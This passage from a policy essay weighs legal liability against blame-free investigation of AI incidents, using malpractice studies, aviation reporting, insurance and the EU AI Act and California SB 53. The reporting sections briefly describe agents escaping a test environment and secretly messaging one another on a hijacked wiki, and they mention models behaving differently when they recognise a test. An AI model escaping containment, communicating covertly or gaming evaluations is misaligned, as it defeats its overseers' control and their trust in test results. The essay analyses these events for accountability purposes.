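A developer also has reasons not to look for problems. Its own test results could help a plaintiff prove causation and support punitive damages by showing that the developer knew about the risk. Releasing a model for anyone to download can be riskier than running it on the developer's servers, but it makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. Ramakrishnan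 therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate before anyone gets hurt, and to give independent parties the power to check.

### What happened when states limited damages

Many American states have capped the damages that patients can recover for pain and suffering. If the threat of liability makes hospitals safer, the caps should have made them more dangerous.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that patient safety declined after states capped malpractice damages. They compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, using 22 measures of patient safety. According to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, they estimated that preventable injuries and other adverse events rose by 16 per cent, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31 per cent. Engstrom, reviewing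 an earlier draft that put the rise at 10 to 15 per cent, notes that safety declined gradually and that the additional mistakes were rarely fatal. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that something else might have changed in those five states.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that caps had almost no effect. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005, when many more states introduced or abolished caps. In the simplest comparisons, deaths from selected conditions, avoidable hospital admissions and injuries to mothers in childbirth changed by about 2 per cent or less, and not always for the worse. The data were consistent with a deterioration of 4 to 7 per cent at most.

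The different measures explain part of the disagreement. If the extra mistakes rarely kill anyone, they won't show up in a study of death rates. But injuries in childbirth are also mostly non-fatal, and Frakes and Jena found no clear increase in those either.

Most other studies also found little effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability risk goes with better care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link, and none of the seven on readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) considered more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally had not led to worse outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for that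 review, and hospitals benefit from caps.

Needleman, who argues for raising California's cap, replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a change in rare events. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, add that the Mello review combined subtle legal changes with very different measures of risk, which may have hidden an effect. These objections are reasonable, but a small effect is still more likely than a large one, which so many studies would probably have detected.

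Liability also changes behaviour in ways that do not help patients. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment at military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent without measurably harming patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* reports that patients who could not sue received 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Similarly, a deployer that fears lawsuits might make its agent request approval at every step. This would help the deployer blame users, but it would also teach them to approve requests without reading them.

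Evidence from outside medicine is no clearer. Engstrom describes studies of no-fault car insurance, which makes careless driving cheaper. Some found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states. Rubin and Shepherd associate American tort reforms between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. This association doesn't establish that the reforms prevented those deaths, and one of the reforms they studied was associated with more deaths.

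Frakes and Jena's other result is more useful for AI. Courts in some states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by a national standard. In states where care had been worse than average, deaths from the selected conditions then fell by 9 per cent, avoidable admissions by 22 per cent and injuries to mothers by 29 per cent. Care did not clearly get worse in states that started above average. Telling doctors to meet a higher standard therefore seems to have improved care more than changing how much they might have to pay.

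The malpractice results apply only loosely to AI companies. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums rarely depend on their own claims, so a careless doctor may hardly notice a large award. A software company can bear the cost more directly and can change its product for every customer at once. But a software company, unlike a doctor, can limit a customer's damages to a year's fees. The finding about standards suggests that courts could prevent more repeats by stating clearly which of an agent's actions need human approval than by raising awards. However, the national standard described what good doctors already did, and deployers of AI agents have no settled practice for a court to adopt.

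### The case for blame-free analysis

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The United incident caused no loss, so nobody could have sued over it.

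Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports of such near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and regulation have also improved, and there is no comparable group of American pilots without the system. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary. The main evidence for the system is therefore the hazards that were corrected after people reported them. These corrections are good evidence that reporting works, but they don't show how many accidents it prevents.

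Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a similar database for AI. Near misses would be harder to collect than in aviation, because a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, while a shop manager may never learn that an agent almost paid a fraudster. Much of the reporting would have to come from deployers' logs, which deployers may be reluctant to share because they compete with one another.

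### Weak fixes and ignored recommendations

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence on root-cause analysis, and it is discouraging. They investigate sentinel events, which are incidents that kill or seriously harm patients. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* reports that the frequency of these events has barely changed in recent years. It cites an American study of 320 investigation reports, in which the most common types of recommendation were less likely to prevent a repeat, and an Australian study of 227 reports, in which only a small proportion of recommendations were high quality. Most of the Dutch hospital executives surveyed in another study said that such events had happened again.

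Training is a typical weak recommendation. An example of a strong one, from *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, is changing the electronic record so that only a sufficiently senior doctor can authorise altering the criteria for an emergency call.

In one study described by *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident*, local managers rated 277 changes that their hospitals had made after investigations. They said that 84 per cent had made things better and none had made things worse, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals. None of the studies in that review gave comprehensive figures on whether incidents recurred, though one reported that similar incidents had happened again despite several investigations.

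These results show that hospitals often use root-cause analysis badly, but they don't show what would have happened without it. Strong fixes may also be easier for AI companies than for hospitals. A hospital has to redesign equipment or retrain hundreds of staff, while Railway changed how its API handled deletions within days of the PocketOS incident. The shop has less of this advantage because it depends on other companies to make most of the strong fixes.

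No published study appears to have tested whether organisations that use CAST have fewer repeat accidents than those that use another method or none. The fertiliser-plant comparison tested whether analysts using STPA, CAST's forward-looking counterpart, could identify a hazard. Prevention requires that, but an organisation can identify a hazard and still fail to remove it. A convincing test would randomly assign similar incidents to CAST or a simpler analysis, then count repeats and record which recommendations the organisations carried out. A deployer with thousands of customers and frequent small failures could run such a test more easily than an airline.

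Investigators usually cannot make anyone follow their advice. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they had designed them for. In February 2020 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that the other five had responded and Tesla had not. By then the crash in *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs alleged the same problem, had happened. Following the recommendation might have prevented it, but Tesla faced large damages for ignoring the problem only when the plaintiffs sued.

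### Can insurers put a price on a finding?

An insurer could connect the two approaches by charging less to companies that fix the problems investigators find. Suppose it covers the furniture shop against false invoices. It can expect to pay $480 a year if the shop has no list of approved payees and almost nothing if it has one. It might charge $600 without the list and $150 with it. The $450 saving is more than the $300 the list costs, so the shop has a reason to create one before anything goes wrong. The insurer pays the shop directly, so this works even for a $4,800 loss that nobody would sue over.

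For this to happen, the insurer has to know that the list matters and whether the shop has one. Otherwise it will charge every shop the same, much as malpractice insurers do with doctors. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers are not yet close to having this information for AI agents. Most of their exposure is "silent coverage", older policies that may cover losses caused by agents even though nobody considered agents when setting the price. Nearly half the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

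Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured technical report on the causes before settling a major claim. This is a good idea because it would give companies a financial reason to investigate and give insurers findings to use when setting the next premium. They also want insurers to use performance tests to set prices, since agents change too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an insurer relying on scores alone could give a discount to the wrong agent.

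Trout and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent from medicine. In the 1980s, anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project, which pooled the records produced by malpractice claims. Doctors searched these records for patterns instead of someone to blame, and the resulting improvements in practice helped to reduce deaths sharply. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so their optimism about repeating this success deserves some caution.

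Insurance is weakest where many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims in a day. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those companies for now. This would protect the insurers, but premiums would no longer reflect the failures that model developers are best placed to prevent.

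### Which approach suits which failure?

Blame-free analysis is better suited to small, repeated harms. One misdirected email may not justify a lawsuit or an investigation, but a deployer that sees 100 a week can look for a pattern and fix it. The deployer may still need an insurer or a regulator to give it a reason to look, because most of the harm falls on other people.

New kinds of failure also need engineering analysis before liability can work well, because the company responsible can argue that the first accident was unforeseeable, which weakens the victim's claim. If that company publishes its findings, other companies can protect their customers, and any that do nothing will find it much harder to call the next accident unforeseeable. Publishing therefore makes liability more effective against other companies, but it also gives victims of the first company evidence to use against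 it.

Neither approach is adequate for rare catastrophes. A developer cannot pay for a loss many times larger than its assets, and investigators cannot wait for several disasters to learn from. Analysts can use STPA to look for catastrophic hazards in advance, but someone needs the power to delay a release until the developer has dealt with them. Trout and colleagues suggest a shared insurer for model developers, with governments covering the most extreme losses. That would help compensate victims, but it would prevent a catastrophe only if the insurer or the government could also require safeguards.

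Liability's advantage is clearest when a company knows about a hazard and declines to fix it. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters but failed to act for organisational, political or economic reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX, and that subsystem later contributed to fatal crashes. Another report on a hazard managers already know about is unlikely to change their minds, but large enough damages might. The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla could be large enough, if the award survives the appeal.

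## Can one incident be both investigated and litigated?

Holding a company liable for an incident can conflict with investigating it for safety, because both draw on the same evidence. Suppose an engineer tells an investigator that the software company's testers had seen the furniture shop's agent email strangers, and that the company released it anyway to meet a deadline. That statement would help the company and its competitors prevent another misdirected email, but it would also help the woman whose address the agent disclosed prove carelessness. Engineers will probably say less if they expect their words to reach her lawyer, but she may have no proof if the law keeps those words secret.

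### Accident reports in aviation

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an air accident investigation. Under it, countries should not release records such as witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions for other purposes. But a national authority can release a record if it decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations.

Investigators normally publish their final report, but countries differ on whether courts may use it as evidence. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the English Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger who had died in a biplane accident use the official accident report against the pilot. But in the United States, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b) bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident.

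Under the NTSB's regulations, this ban covers the board's own report, which contains its analysis and the probable cause, but not investigators' factual reports. Investigators can testify about facts but cannot give opinions. After the Tempe crash, Elaine Herzberg's family could have used the factual record of the car's last seconds, but not the board's conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. They would have needed their own expert to testify to that.

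The statute mentions only actions for damages. An AI rule with the same wording would not have stopped LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, from citing an investigator's conclusions, because LASST is seeking an injunction. It would not cover criminal prosecutions either.

### Repairs and internal reviews

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be used as evidence of fault. In a federal court, PocketOS could not offer Railway's new 48-hour delay on deletions as proof that Railway had been negligent. It could use the change for another purpose, such as showing that a delay was feasible if Railway disputed that. It could also point to the delay on Railway's dashboard,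 which the rule does not cover because it was in place before the incident.

The investigation that leads to a repair often lacks the repair's protection from being used as evidence. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash, because the test looked for a flaw rather than correcting one. By the same reasoning, if a developer replays an agent's mistake and then retrains the model, a plaintiff might be able to use the replay as evidence but not the retraining.

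California has a similar rule, but its highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The court thought a mass manufacturer would improve a dangerous product anyway, to avoid many more lawsuits. That argument is fairly convincing for a software company with thousands of customers, as long as enough of them would sue.

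Hospitals have much stronger protection. Under a 2005 federal statute, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and people suing the hospital generally cannot obtain it. They can still get the patient's medical records and anything else the hospital keeps for other purposes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court refused to extend this privilege to incident reports that state law already required. This limit matters for AI, where much of the reporting is becoming compulsory.

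No such privilege exists for AI companies, so they must rely on their lawyers. American courts generally protect documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. The American bank Capital One tried to use this protection after a 2019 data breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States. It had hired the security firm Mandiant before the breach, and afterwards its lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work.

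In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on its data breach to the plaintiffs. The court applied a but-for test to the report instead of the breach, and decided that the bank would have obtained a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that the report had business uses.

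Other companies have kept such reports secret by giving them to fewer people, but this makes the reports less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), drawing on more than 60 interviews, found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements and strictly limit who can read the investigators' conclusions. As a result, the engineers who have to prevent the next breach may never see them. Plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts, because privilege protects what people write to their lawyers but not the events they describe.

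### What AI companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

| | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
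|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name | Model developers that signed the code | Frontier developers |
| Longest time allowed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
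| Causal analysis | The provider must investigate and correct the problem. | The report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. | A brief summary is enough. |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The reporting deadlines run from when the provider learns of the incident. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) repeats that a likely cause is enough. Seghir and van den Broek, consultants at RSM Netherlands, add that the link can be indirect, so a provider cannot avoid reporting just because a person acted on the system's output.

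Article 73 uses a much wider idea of causation than proximate cause, and it doesn't depend on whether the harm was foreseeable or anyone was careless. That makes sense for a reporting duty, because the provider has to decide whether to report before it has finished investigating. For the same reason, a report should count for little as evidence that the provider is liable.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps both engineers and victims, since neither can replay an agent that the provider has already changed. The provider can still make an urgent repair if it tells the authorities first.

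Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers will probably have little to report under it before December 2027. A few days before it took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation also exempts most systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

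The European Commission was also late with its official guidance, which was due by August 2025. It published only a draft that September and was still preparing the final version late that year. Its notice about the draft, *AI Act* (2025), lists both accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of reporting, two aims that Annex 13 keeps separate.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report must cover the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective action. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule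 suits root-cause analysis, because a developer that has to name a cause within five days will often name the most obvious one.

### Reports on the recent incidents

These rules fit the incidents of 2026 badly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

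OpenAI could dispute each part of that definition. Its agents escaped from their test environment, but whether they deceived OpenAI depends on what they were trying to do and whether they hid it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to start an investigation, yet a developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether it must report. The European test of a reasonably likely link partly avoids this problem.

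The gap in European law concerns unreleased models, such as the main one in the Hugging Face breach. MLex (2026) reports a debate over the Act's exemption for research and testing, which excludes testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a contained test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

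OpenAI also reported a stranger incident, in which its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts there and passed messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, and that neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said which rule required the report or when OpenAI sent it. Outside researchers had found the agents, which shows a weakness in any system that relies on companies to report their own incidents.

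Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the code made this report easier to file. The code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". It also tells developers to use information about near misses in their own risk assessments, although the Act never mentions them. OpenAI also had other reasons to report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards.

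### Could a victim use these reports in court?

The California Legislature exempted reports under SB 53 from the state's public records law, though officials can pass them to the governor, the legislature and other government bodies. A journalist therefore cannot get a report from the state, but a plaintiff can probably still demand a copy from the company, because an exemption from public records law is not a privilege in litigation. The state must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

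In Europe, the AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential information secret. The 2026 amendment adds that the AI Office may use what it collects through its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. That limit doesn't clearly stop a national court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of that information. Under the new product liability directive, a manufacturer that refuses such an order faces a presumption that its product was defective.

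The code's sentence about wrongdoing gives companies little protection in court. Under it, a judge should not treat the act of reporting as a confession, but the root-cause analysis may still describe missed warnings that are damaging. The *Capital One* approach would not help an American developer much either, because a company that writes a report to satisfy a regulator would have written it even if nobody had threatened to sue. AI companies therefore have to write candid causal analyses without clear assurance that victims' lawyers will not read them, so they will probably have lawyers edit the analyses.

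### Proposals for an AI investigator

METR has called for independent researchers, and Arnold and Llerena also want authorities with investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every question that a new kind of incident will raise. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach include how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

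The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows why an investigator needs a firm legal basis. The government set up the board in 2022 without the power to compel evidence. The board still investigated the theft of senior officials' emails from Microsoft's systems, and its 2024 report found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another major attack. The board would have been harder to stop if Congress had established it by statute.

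England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in 2023, is a better template. It can require people to provide evidence but generally cannot disclose what they say. Nobody can use its reports to establish liability unless the High Court allows it. An AI equivalent would also need access to unreleased models and engineers who could replay an agent's actions.

Other proposals would protect incident reports instead of creating an investigator. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that the law does not punish the companies that look hardest for problems. That would work for thousands of misdirected emails but not well for the most serious incidents, because so few companies train frontier models that a short description would often identify the developer.

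NASA's reporting system protects pilots in a different way. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Such a system would suit near misses with AI agents well, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted way of collecting them. But regulators would have to grant the waiver, and a deployer may worry more about its customers than about regulators.

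A 2022 federal statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps a company's report to the government out of court, along with any drafts the company wrote only to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still obtain logs, emails and other records created for other reasons. Congress could copy this rule almost word for word for AI incidents and the lawsuits that follow them.

A further step would be to share one factual record. An investigator would collect the agent's logs, the model version, the permissions and any earlier warnings, then give the same file to the company, the victim and the regulator to analyse for their own purposes. In the shop's case, the woman's lawyer could use the file to argue that omitting an approval step was careless, and an engineer could use it to decide where to add one. The investigator's opinion about causes would stay out of court, as the NTSB's does.

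Such an arrangement should also correct a weakness in the NTSB's practice. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines help with its technical work but excludes people who represent claimants, so companies may understand an accident many months before the victims do. Manufacturers' experts are useful to an investigation, and a body investigating AI failures would need the developer's help even more. But it could still give victims each part of the factual record as soon as it was ready, with limits on disclosing private data and security flaws.

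### Does protection shelter wrongdoing?

If the law had barred LASST from using OpenAI's published report, the nonprofit might never have known about the alerts in May and June, and OpenAI could have avoided the lawsuit by being candid. A company could also abuse such a rule by putting its most damaging documents in a protected report. Protection would do the most harm when managers knew about a hazard and ignored it, because that is when the threat of damages is most useful.

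Supporters of protection reply that the law can leave facts available to litigants and shield only opinions and voluntary statements. The engineer's words to the investigator would stay out of court, but the woman's lawyer could still use the test results the engineer described and question the engineer under oath. She would still have access to all the evidence she could have obtained without an investigation.

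This reply works particularly well for AI agents because much of the evidence is recorded automatically. Aviation rules protect pilots' statements because frightened pilots may stop talking, but a log records the same events whether or not a court will read it. Companies might still keep fewer logs, but lawmakers could prevent this by requiring logs of risky actions.

The reply is less convincing about the start of a lawsuit. An American plaintiff has to describe a plausible case before a court will order the defendant to disclose anything, and an outsider may not know which log to ask for. Any protection for investigation reports should therefore let a victim use a published report to prepare a complaint, even if a jury never sees the report.

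Replays are hard to classify as fact or opinion. They exist only because somebody investigated, so a rule protecting everything an investigation produces would cover them. But a victim cannot run an unreleased model, and a replay may be the only good evidence of whether a different instruction or an approval step would have prevented the harm. The best rule would probably treat the replay's settings and results as facts and protect only the investigator's view of who should have acted differently.

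A developer might refuse to allow replays on those terms. An investigator that depends on a developer's invitation, as METR did at OpenAI, may have to promise more secrecy to get access. A law that let investigators compel access would reduce the need for such promises and could leave more of the evidence open to victims.
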